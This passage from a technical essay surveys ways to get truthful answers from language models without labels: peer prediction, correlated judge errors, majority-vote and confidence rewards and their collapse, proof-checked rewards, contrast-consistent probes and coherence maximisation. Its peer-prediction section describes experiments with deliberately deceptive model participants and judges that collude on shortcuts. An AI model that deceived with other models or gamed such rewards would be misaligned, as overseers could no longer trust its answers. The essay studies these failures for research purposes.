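If everyone swaps yes and no, the correlation between their answers doesn't change, which is the same ambiguity as between accuracies of 0.9 and 0.1. Shnayder and colleagues don't expect people to swap, because they would have to coordinate and would gain nothing.

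Shared shortcuts are a more serious problem. Suppose two judges stop reading the essays and pass any that are longer than average. They agree on every essay and earn 0.5, more than twice what the two honest judges earned. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and credit Gao and colleagues (2016) with pointing it out. Gao and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of reports against the truth.

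### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of participant t's answer before and after it reads the answer from participant s. The score for s is

log P(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log P(Aₜ),

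averaged over the choices of t. This is the pointwise mutual information of the two answers as the expert estimates it, so the method rewards answers for their association with other answers, much as the web-text objective rewards continuations for their association with a prefix.

If participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for participants and experts whose beliefs differ, if there are many of both and their beliefs are drawn from the same distribution. In these theorems, an honest answer is the one a model privately believes, which may be wrong. The theorems don't cover models that deceive together.

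In the training experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used an expert with only 135 million parameters to score answers from four copies of the original model, one of which had instructions to deceive. Training with DPO on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. This method worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

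Three of the four participants were honest, and this proportion affects the result. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half the group. Results were generally better with a 360-million-parameter expert, but mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

Smaller experts also did better in other tests. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct:

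| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what the participant tells it, and this widens the gap between helpful and misleading answers. They note that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low. Across whole subjects, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

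The negative values are the main difficulty. With the largest expert, higher-scoring answers were less likely to be correct, and this could not have been detected from the scores alone. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers. That is sensible, but it means using labels of the target to decide which version of the method to trust.

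### How often different models make the same mistake

All of these methods work best when different models make different mistakes, but there is evidence that they often don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

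An attractive wrong option could explain much of the overlap in judges' errors, but it would still violate the independence assumption, which requires errors to be unrelated once the correct answer is known. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the models that missed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

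Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this dependence does to a panel. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For k judges with average error correlation φ, the effective number of independent votes is

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ),

which is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was 72% accurate, compared with about 94% if judges with the same error rates had erred independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

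Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on sentences where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and to 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with fixed correct choices. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456.

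Other measurements also show dependent errors, though the size of the dependence varies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight judges on RewardBench, which makes them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not simply explain the shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of that correlation probably reflects events that surprised everyone, so it is weaker evidence of shared misconceptions.

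Estimating each judge's error rates did little to help Kohli's panel. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the main dataset, below the simple majority vote, and gained at most 0.8 points over the vote on the other three. The three-judge formula shows how correlated errors distort the estimates. If judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 had Kohli's error correlation of 0.391 in every pair, the formula would give estimates of 0.91, 0.91 and 0.82, overrating the two weaker judges and making the second appear as accurate as the best.

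Checking these ratings would take few labels. If the second judge's true accuracy is 0.8, its measured accuracy on 100 randomly chosen questions with known answers would have a standard error of about 0.04. That is small enough to cast serious doubt on a rating of 0.91.

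## Majority votes and confidence as training rewards

A single language model can supply all the votes. If we ask it the same question 16 times, training can reward the answers that match the most common one. These votes are not independent like those of separate judges, because the model's misconceptions affect all of them. Training also uses the votes to change the model rather than to estimate its accuracy.

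Zuo and colleagues (2025) called this method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), because a model can train on the very questions it must answer, without their solutions. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, state its reward as follows. Let y₁, …, y_N be the sampled responses to a question, let a(y) be the final answer in response y, and let â be the most common final answer. Then

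r(yᵢ) = 1 if a(yᵢ) = â, and 0 otherwise.

The most common answer counts as the majority even if it gets less than half the votes. GRPO or a similar algorithm then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

Intuitor, which Zhao and colleagues also published in 2025, rewards confidence instead. Before writing each token, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If p_t is this distribution at token t, U is the even distribution over a vocabulary of V tokens, and the response has T tokens, the reward is

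r(y) = (1/T) Σ_t KL(U ‖ p_t), where KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ_v log(V p(v)).

This is the response's self-certainty. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the value is 0 when the probabilities are equal, 0.43 when they are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and 2.08 when they are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%.

### Every unanimous answer is an optimum

A policy that always gives the same answer to a question earns the full majority reward, because every sample matches the most common answer. A policy that sometimes gives a different answer earns less on average. The optimal policies are therefore those that give one fixed answer to each question. With ten questions and three possible answers to each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such policies. Only one is right on every question, and 1,024 are wrong on every question. Adding questions doesn't help, because the reward on each question depends only on the answers to that question.

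Self-certainty has no maximum, since the divergence grows without limit as any token's probability approaches zero. A policy can therefore achieve an arbitrarily high score with correct answers, wrong answers or nonsense.

Which optimum majority training approaches depends on where it starts. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training draws enough samples that A always wins the vote. Suppose also that each answer has its own adjustable score, and that the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the score of answer a is

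π(a)(r(a) − r̄),

where π(a) is the answer's probability and r̄ is the average reward, here 0.5. The gradients are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for A, 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15 for B and 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10 for C. Repeatedly adding the current gradients to the scores changes the probabilities as follows:

| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
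| 10 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If A is correct, the model's accuracy on this question rises from 50% towards 100%. If B is correct, it falls from 30% towards zero. The reward rises identically in both cases. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy limits the size of the change but doesn't reverse its direction. With A as the rewarded answer and a penalty strength of β = 1, the best policy gives A 73% of the time.

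In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the general result that gradient ascent on the majority reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. They call this model collapse. Their analysis assumes a negligible drift penalty, very small training steps, and a separate adjustable score for every possible answer to every question.

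The last assumption matters because, without it, a model could learn to answer "0" to every maths problem, which Zhang and colleagues warn could earn the full reward. That policy is an optimum, but training with separate scores would not normally reach it, because the model would settle on the answer it initially favoured for each question. For "0" to take over, training on some questions must change the answers to others, which can happen in real networks because all questions share the same parameters.

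The proposition also describes a limit that a short run may never approach. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TTRL raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 63.6% to 67.8%, compared with 67.4% for GRPO with the true answers.

### Votes that improve with training

If training only made a model settle on its initially most common answer to each question, its single answers could become at most as accurate as its starting majority vote, and the majority vote would not improve. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *WRONG VOTES, RIGHT GRADIENTS* that TTRL's results contradict both predictions. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, the model's single answers were also more accurate on average than the original vote.

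Some of this improvement may have little to do with voting, because Qwen models can also improve with rewards unrelated to correctness. But Wilson and colleagues found a similar effect on problems outside the training set. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the majority reward for 20 steps, then tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, 13 of those (20%) became right, compared with about 7% from resampling alone. Only three of the 68 right majorities became wrong. Training on some questions therefore improved the answers to others, which would be impossible if every answer had its own separate score.

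### Errors that cancel across questions

Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at a whole training step. GRPO calculates a gradient for each question in a batch, adds the gradients, and updates the shared parameters once. G_true is the sum when the rewards come from the true answers, and G_vote is the sum when they come from majority votes. Questions with a correct majority contribute the same gradient to both sums, so only those with a wrong majority make the sums differ.

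A wrong majority vote has little effect on the model's responses to its own question. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's responses to it. In the 4-billion-parameter model's first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority and a mixture of right and wrong responses. To a first approximation, the update based on majority votes still increased the probability of a correct answer on 82% of them, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong vote.

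The researchers split the majority update into two parts,

G_vote = (1 − b)G_true + E,

where E is at right angles to G_true. The shrinkage b shortens the useful part of the step without turning it. The misdirection R is the length of E divided by the length of G_true, so it measures how far the update points elsewhere. If b is 0, the update is off course by the angle whose tangent is R.

Suppose a fraction ε of the B questions in a batch have wrong majorities. Let s_g be the typical length of one question's true gradient, and let ρ_g measure how closely the true gradients of different questions align. It is roughly their average cosine, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for gradients at right angles. Let s_e and ρ_e be the same quantities for the errors. Then

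R² = ε (s_e²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

The formula follows from how vectors add. The length of their sum eventually grows in proportion to their number if they share a direction, but only with the square root of their number if they don't, because much of each vector cancels against the others. The next table shows the case where 40% of the votes are wrong, ρ_g = 0.02, b = 0, and the errors are typically as long as the true gradients.

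| Questions in the batch | Angle off course, errors unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | Angle off course, errors aligned (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30° | 31° |
| 100 | 20° | 26° |
| 1,000 | 8° | 22° |
| Unlimited | 0° | 22° |

With unrelated errors, a large enough batch gives the right direction however many votes are wrong. With aligned errors, enlarging the batch stops helping.

Wilson and colleagues measured the alignment in the 4-billion-parameter model. The true gradients had an average cosine of 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. For the errors, the averages were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about as low as for random rewards. The true gradients' cosines are also small, but they add up over a batch of 256 questions.

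### The comparison on five models

To compare the updates directly, the researchers scored the same responses with both rewards. They split the questions in half and measured the cosine between the majority update on one half and the true-answer update on the other. They used the cosine between the two halves' true-answer updates as the benchmark, rather than 1, because even true-answer updates differ when they come from different questions.

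They also estimated what the cosine between a majority update and a true-answer update would be with unlimited questions. The estimate is X/√(YZ), where X is the measured cosine between those two updates, Y is the cosine between two true-answer updates, and Z is the cosine between two majority updates. For the smallest model this is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.

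| Model | Two true-answer updates | Majority and true-answer updates | Estimate for unlimited questions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

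The result is most precise for the smallest model. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the interval still includes a cosine of 0.92, an angle of about 23 degrees.

The table also leaves out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because rewards based on the true answers produce no update on them. A majority vote can still reward one wrong answer over another when all the responses are wrong. When the researchers included the omitted questions for the 4-billion-parameter model, the estimate stayed close to 1, at 0.985, but the misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Wrong votes on questions the model always got wrong therefore add a lot of noise, even if it would average out in a larger batch.

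### Random flips and flips by a rule

A further test separated the number of errors from their pattern. Suppose each true reward r, which is 0 or 1, changes to the other value with probability ε. Its expected value becomes

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = (1 − 2ε)r + ε.

GRPO subtracts the average reward for the question, which removes the final ε, so the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the true one. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the expected update points in the same direction as the true one but is 40% as long.

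Wilson and colleagues compared this with flips that followed the same rule on every question, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives the estimated cosine with the true-answer update for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Approximate share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by response length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
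| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The estimate for 30% random flips is too noisy for a reliable interval, but the derivation predicts a cosine of 1. When the same share is flipped by length, the update points slightly away from the true one. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a reward will do.

Confidence rewards are more vulnerable to shared errors because they favour a certain kind of response on every question. The cosine similarity between Intuitor's update and the true-answer update was 0.90 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.54 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing the effect of response length raised these figures to 0.97 and 0.96, so the reward partly tracked length. For the two Llama models, the similarity after this correction was only 0.76 and 0.79.

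### A good direction and a correct optimum

Training on either of two objectives can change a model in the same direction at first, even if the objectives have different optima. Suppose a model has one parameter w, and the two losses are (w − 1)² and (w − 3)². At w = 0, training on either loss increases w. But training on the first loss stops at w = 1, so the initial agreement would mislead someone who wanted w = 3.

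The gradient comparison is evidence about steps of this kind, but it doesn't eliminate any optimum of the majority reward. That reward is still at its maximum when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. All the model's responses to the question then earn the same reward, so the question no longer contributes to the update.

Wilson and colleagues' training runs show the difference. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model once with majority votes and once with true answers, using the same questions at each step. After 20 steps, the majority update still had 98% of the true update's component and was only 14 degrees off course. But the results on MATH-500 had separated:

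| | Gain in single-answer accuracy | Gain in accuracy of a 64-sample vote |
|---|---|---|
| Majority reward | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| True answers | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Training on majority votes achieved about 90% of the single-answer improvement that training on true answers did, but only about a quarter of the improvement in the vote. Most of its benefit came from the model giving its existing majority answer more often. The model also increasingly agreed with its own mistakes. On the training questions, the gap between the majority reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points, whereas it stayed at 9 or 10 points under training on true answers.

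Using 512 questions per step instead of 256 didn't clearly close the gap, so noise within each batch is probably not the main cause. Small errors can also accumulate across steps. Over nine steps, errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for the true updates. If that similarity persisted for 1,000 steps of equal size, the sum of the errors would be more than five times as long as the sum of errors with no shared direction. Nobody has measured whether it persists. The runs lasted 26 steps and trained only one model.

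The 2.6-point gain is also much smaller than TTRL's 18.8 points, but the two results aren't directly comparable because TTRL used a different model and trained on the test questions. Cancellation explains how the vote can improve, but it may not account for all of TTRL's improvement.

### Weak models and long runs

Roy and colleagues compared the two rewards on Qwen models of four sizes. These are their results on MATH-500, in per cent:

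| Parameters | Before training | True answers | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 |

Training on majority votes worked almost as well as training on true answers for the largest model, but it destroyed the smallest model's ability to solve these problems. Roy and colleagues found that early in training the smallest model's samples often contained no correct answer, so the vote could only reward a wrong one. The misdirection formula suggests that this is dangerous even if the errors are unrelated, because misdirection is measured relative to the true update, which is weak when few questions have any correct responses.

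Improved reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the jump in the second row. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 55% of the much easier GSM8K word problems but only 3.8% of MATH-500, a lower score than the smallest model's. It may have been able to solve many of the MATH-500 problems but failed to present the answers in the required form. Gains on MATH-500 can also come with losses on other benchmarks. Training on self-certainty lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy from 73.3% to 26.6%.

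To remedy this, Roy and colleagues started with easy problems, added generated ones of known difficulty, and ignored any question on which no answer appeared twice. The smallest model then reached 32.8% on MATH-500, close to the 33.8% it reached when trained on true answers.

Longer training exposed further failures. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 questions, using majority voting and self-certainty as rewards. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, and majority voting brought lasting improvement only to models with extra training in mathematics. On science questions, a general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with majority voting improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps, converging on a single output that maximised agreement.

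Shafayat and colleagues (2025) had already found that prolonged training on such rewards can end in collapse. Before that point, their results varied widely. On a 7-billion-parameter maths model, training on majority votes matched training on true answers, according to approximate figures that Wilson and colleagues read from a graph. On a 14-billion-parameter model, voting raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 52% to 71%, while true answers raised it to 86.5%, so a larger model alone doesn't ensure that voting works as well as true answers.

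Rahman and colleagues think the important property is whether the model's written reasoning supports its answers. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 problems with full reasoning. Majority voting then improved the model substantially. The same preparation with only final solutions did not produce this improvement. This is good evidence that preparation matters, but the preparation itself depended on labels, because the researchers had kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

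He and colleagues (2026) study how far this kind of training can scale. According to Wilson and colleagues, that study shows that such rewards can reinforce a model's existing preferences regardless of correctness. The explanation treats each question separately, as in the example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It doesn't explain the repaired majorities, but it does describe the optima that training moves towards. If a model's favourite answers are wrong, more of the same training gives it no new information about which ones to change.

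### Checking the winning answer with a proof

A system can use the vote to propose an answer and something more reliable to decide whether to reward it. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, do this with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. For each question, their system finds the most common answer, translates the question and that answer into a formal statement, and tries to prove it. Let δ be 1 if the proof succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for response i is

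rᵢ = δ × 1[aᵢ = â] + (1 − δ)fᵢ,

where 1[aᵢ = â] is 1 if the response gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise, and fᵢ is a fallback reward. Checking only one answer per question keeps the cost down.

The method needs a fallback because a proof can fail even when the answer is right. The translation may be faulty, or the proof search may run out of time. Rewarding the majority answer anyway would bring back the original problem, while giving every response zero reward would teach the model nothing. Chen and colleagues instead penalise the unproved majority answer and rank the remaining answers by popularity, with rewards that add up to zero.

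Suppose ten responses contain five As, three Bs and two Cs, and the proof of A fails. The majority's share α is 0.5. The system gives each remaining response a score z, the share of the other remaining responses that agree with it. This is 2/4 = 0.5 for a B and 1/4 = 0.25 for a C, and the average z over the five responses is 0.4. With a penalty strength c, the fallback rewards are

−cα + cα² for the majority answer, and α(z − 0.4) + cα² for the others.

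If c is 1, each A gets −0.25, each B gets 0.30 and each C gets 0.175. The policy moves away from A and mainly towards B. Once B is the most common answer, the system tries to prove it, so a correct answer that starts in the minority can eventually receive a proper reward.

This changes the optimum, because a policy that always gives a provable correct answer receives an average reward of 1, while unanimous agreement on a wrong answer receives 0. The reward therefore identifies correctness on questions where the system can prove the right answer, provided the formal statement means the same as the original question. Where the system cannot prove the correct answer, the fallback may push the policy away from that answer.

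Correcting an objective's optimum is easier than getting training to reach it. If all the samples give the same wrong answer, they all earn the same reward, and GRPO again gets no learning signal from that question. The policy must still produce some variety in its answers, or training on other questions must introduce it.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They report that in mathematics it outperformed other methods that don't use human answers, and that its single-answer accuracy was comparable to that of training on true answers. A successful proof labels an answer as correct just as a stored solution does, and that label removes the wrong optima, even though they call the method label-free.

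## Truth sought through consistency among answers

A proof can settle only questions that can be stated formally. For other questions, a system can look for contradictions, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Majority-vote training compares a model's answers to the same question, while another family of methods compares its answers to different questions, in the hope that true answers are more consistent with each other than false ones.

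### A probe for statements and their negations

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They looked for truth in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, because activations might contain the right answer even when the model's output is wrong.

The method makes two versions of each yes/no question, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". A probe, which is a small classifier that receives only the activations, gives each version a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p₊ and p₋, the loss is the average over all questions of

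(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, which would give a loss of 0.25. A probe that ignores its input has a loss of at least 0.2, which it reaches by always outputting 0.4, whereas a probe that outputs 1 for one version and 0 for the other has no loss. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activation from each set of versions, so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the text ended in "yes".

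Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the method was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led the model to give wrong answers. As with the two groups of statements at the start, the loss doesn't determine which side is true, because swapping p₊ and p₋ on every question leaves the loss unchanged.

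### A stray word that has zero loss

Naming the sides is a smaller problem than making sure the probe tracks truth. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can have zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of the question. It outputs the property's value for the "yes" version and the opposite value for the "no" version. The table compares a probe that detects truth with one that detects the word "banana".

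| Question | Truth probe (p₊, p₋) | Word probe (p₊, p₋) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sea salty? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is a banana a fruit? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is the sun cold? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Is a banana a metal? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Both probes have zero loss, but the word probe is right on only two of the four questions. Two outputs give zero loss on each question, so four questions have 16 zero-loss solutions, and each additional question doubles that number.

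One possible reply is that the theorem allows any probe, while the method normally uses a linear one, which can only add up weighted activations. The word "banana" is present in both versions of a question, so detecting it isn't enough. A linear probe needs a direction in the activations that already combines the word with the ending, and is high when the word is present and the ending is "yes" or when the word is absent and the ending is "no". Truth has the same structure, because it depends on whether the ending matches the facts. Representing truth is obviously more useful to a language model than representing the combination with "banana", so the probe might find truth even though the loss doesn't favor it.

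Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractors to film reviews. When they added one of two irrelevant words, "banana" or "shed", to each review, the probe tended to sort the reviews by that word instead of by whether they were positive. When they inserted the opinion of a fictional character called Alice, the probe tended to predict her opinion. A classifier trained with the true labels could still find the right answers in the same activations, so the activations contained the answers, but the objective had led the probe to a different feature. The distractors were deliberately prominent, so the experiments don't show how often the method fails on ordinary text. But without labels, a designer can't tell whether a dataset contains an equally prominent feature.

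### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, accept that many prominent features satisfy simple rules of logic. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), therefore also requires the labels to predict one another. The researchers show a pretrained model a list of examples with their labels, followed by one more example, and read off the probability of each possible label for it. A set of labels has the score

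U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I,

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, I is the number of contradictions between labels, and α, usually 50 at first, sets the balance between the two parts. Checking every possible set is impossible, so the method searches as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples with a logical connection to labelled ones get priority.
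3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
4. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent pair of labels for those examples and keep the pair with the highest score.
5. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If the score has fallen by Δ, keep the new set with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and gradually falls. A set that lowers the score by one point has a 90% chance of surviving at the first step and 46% at the thousandth.
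6. Repeat from step 2, then train the model on the finished labels.

The search's result depends on its initial labels. Starting with none gives the model too little context to identify the task, and accuracy is near chance. If every example starts with a random label, the search often gets stuck in a bad solution.

The logical rules are meant to exclude trivial solutions, because labels are easy to predict if they are all the same. When comparing two responses, ICM requires "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" to have opposite labels. Without this rule, the search almost always gave every comparison the same label. For factual questions, the rule is that two different answers can't both be true. This still allows every answer to be labeled false, but the search rarely did that, and removing the rule made the results only moderately worse.

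### Comparisons with true and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the mathematical task and 70 billion for the others. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after training on labels from each source. The last column gives the accuracy of a contrast-consistent probe.

| Task | True labels | Crowdsourced labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Contrast-consistent search |
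|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

On all three tasks that had true labels, ICM came within about a point of training on those labels. The probe did much worse, even though the researchers used the true labels to pick its best layer and direction. On the blog task, people were right only 60% of the time, so ICM drew out an ability that human labels could not have taught.

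In the Alpaca test set, each label is the majority vote of four people, while the crowdsourced training labels come from one person each. ICM therefore did better than single, noisy judgments, which are a lower standard than careful human labelling.

The models may also have seen GSM8K and TruthfulQA during pretraining. Wen and colleagues point out that accuracy was close to chance before training, but a model that had memorised the answers could still score that low if it didn't understand the new task format. Their work with private data, described below, is better evidence that memorisation doesn't explain the method's success.

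Another experiment replaced ICM's labels with true labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, and the results were always substantially worse. ICM's mistakes apparently fit the model's own concept of the task, so they interfere less with the model's use of that concept. This helps when the concept is close to the target, but training on ICM's labels can't correct the model where the two differ.

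To show this limit, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They had a 70-billion-parameter model judge which of two poems was better and counted the one containing the word "sun" as correct. ICM did no better than guessing. In their terms, the concept wasn't salient to the model, because mentioning the sun plays no part in how it judges poems. Labels based on the word "sun" would satisfy every rule and could be easy to predict from one another once there were enough of them, but nothing directed the search toward them.

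### A reward model without preference labels

Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They had the pretrained model label 5,000 pairs of responses under the description "more helpful, harmless, and honest". Long conversations don't fit into one prompt, so they divided the data into parts, trained the model on all but one, and used it to relabel the remaining part.

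The resulting reward model was 79% accurate on RewardBench, six percentage points better than one trained on 512 human labels. A model trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, where most of the reward models were close to chance, it reached 66%.

Reinforcement learning with the ICM reward model nevertheless produced an assistant that scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, did the scoring, so the result shows only that the two assistants are about equally good by that proxy. Wen and colleagues say that people are still needed to write the description and to check that the model interprets it as intended. Without labels, only that check can catch a misinterpretation that the model applies consistently.

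### Coherence as the probability of all the answers together

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …,

where the model gives the probability of each answer after seeing the earlier ones. If the model follows the rules of probability, the order of the questions doesn't matter and χ is the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together. Real language models obey these rules only approximately, and how large the error is remains an open question.

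An efficient code uses −χ bits to write a set of answers with coherence χ. For example, a set with a probability of one in eight has a coherence of −3 and takes three bits. Maximising coherence therefore means finding the answers with the shortest description in a code that the model's own expectations define.

The most coherent set of answers can be right even when the most probable answer to an individual question is wrong. Suppose a model gives 40% probability to answering two questions both correctly. The other 60% all goes to the same wrong answer to the first question, but is split equally between two wrong answers to the second. On the first question alone, the wrong answer is more probable, at 60% to 40%. Coherence helps here because the errors are split between two pairs of answers with 30% each, which leaves the correct pair the most probable at 40%.

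ICM's score is slightly different, because it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. To see why this matters, suppose a model considers two meanings of the label "True". It gives a 90% probability to the usual meaning and 10% to the reverse, and expects each label to follow the chosen meaning 95% of the time. For four claims, the two scores in natural logarithms are:

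| Labels | Each label predicted from the other three (ICM) | All four labels together (coherence) |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| All reversed | −0.21 | −2.51 |
| Two correct, two reversed | −7.95 | −6.09 |

Both scores rule out the mixture. But three reversed labels are enough for this model to infer that the meaning is reversed, so ICM's score barely distinguishes the truth from its opposite. Coherence separates them by 2.2, the natural logarithm of 90/10, because it counts the model's initial expectation once. This difference stays about the same however many claims we add.

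In this idealised model, a search that started from wrong labels would keep adding wrong ones. Real models seem less affected by the starting labels. When Wen and colleagues started ICM from entirely wrong labels on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately, so the usual meaning of "True" evidently still influenced the predictions.

### What the theorems guarantee

The proved guarantees of Qiu and colleagues are for designers who have some correct labels. Suppose they have N labels for randomly chosen questions, and a set of answers takes D bits to describe. With probability 1 − δ, the set's accuracy on all the questions differs from its accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

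√((2D + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

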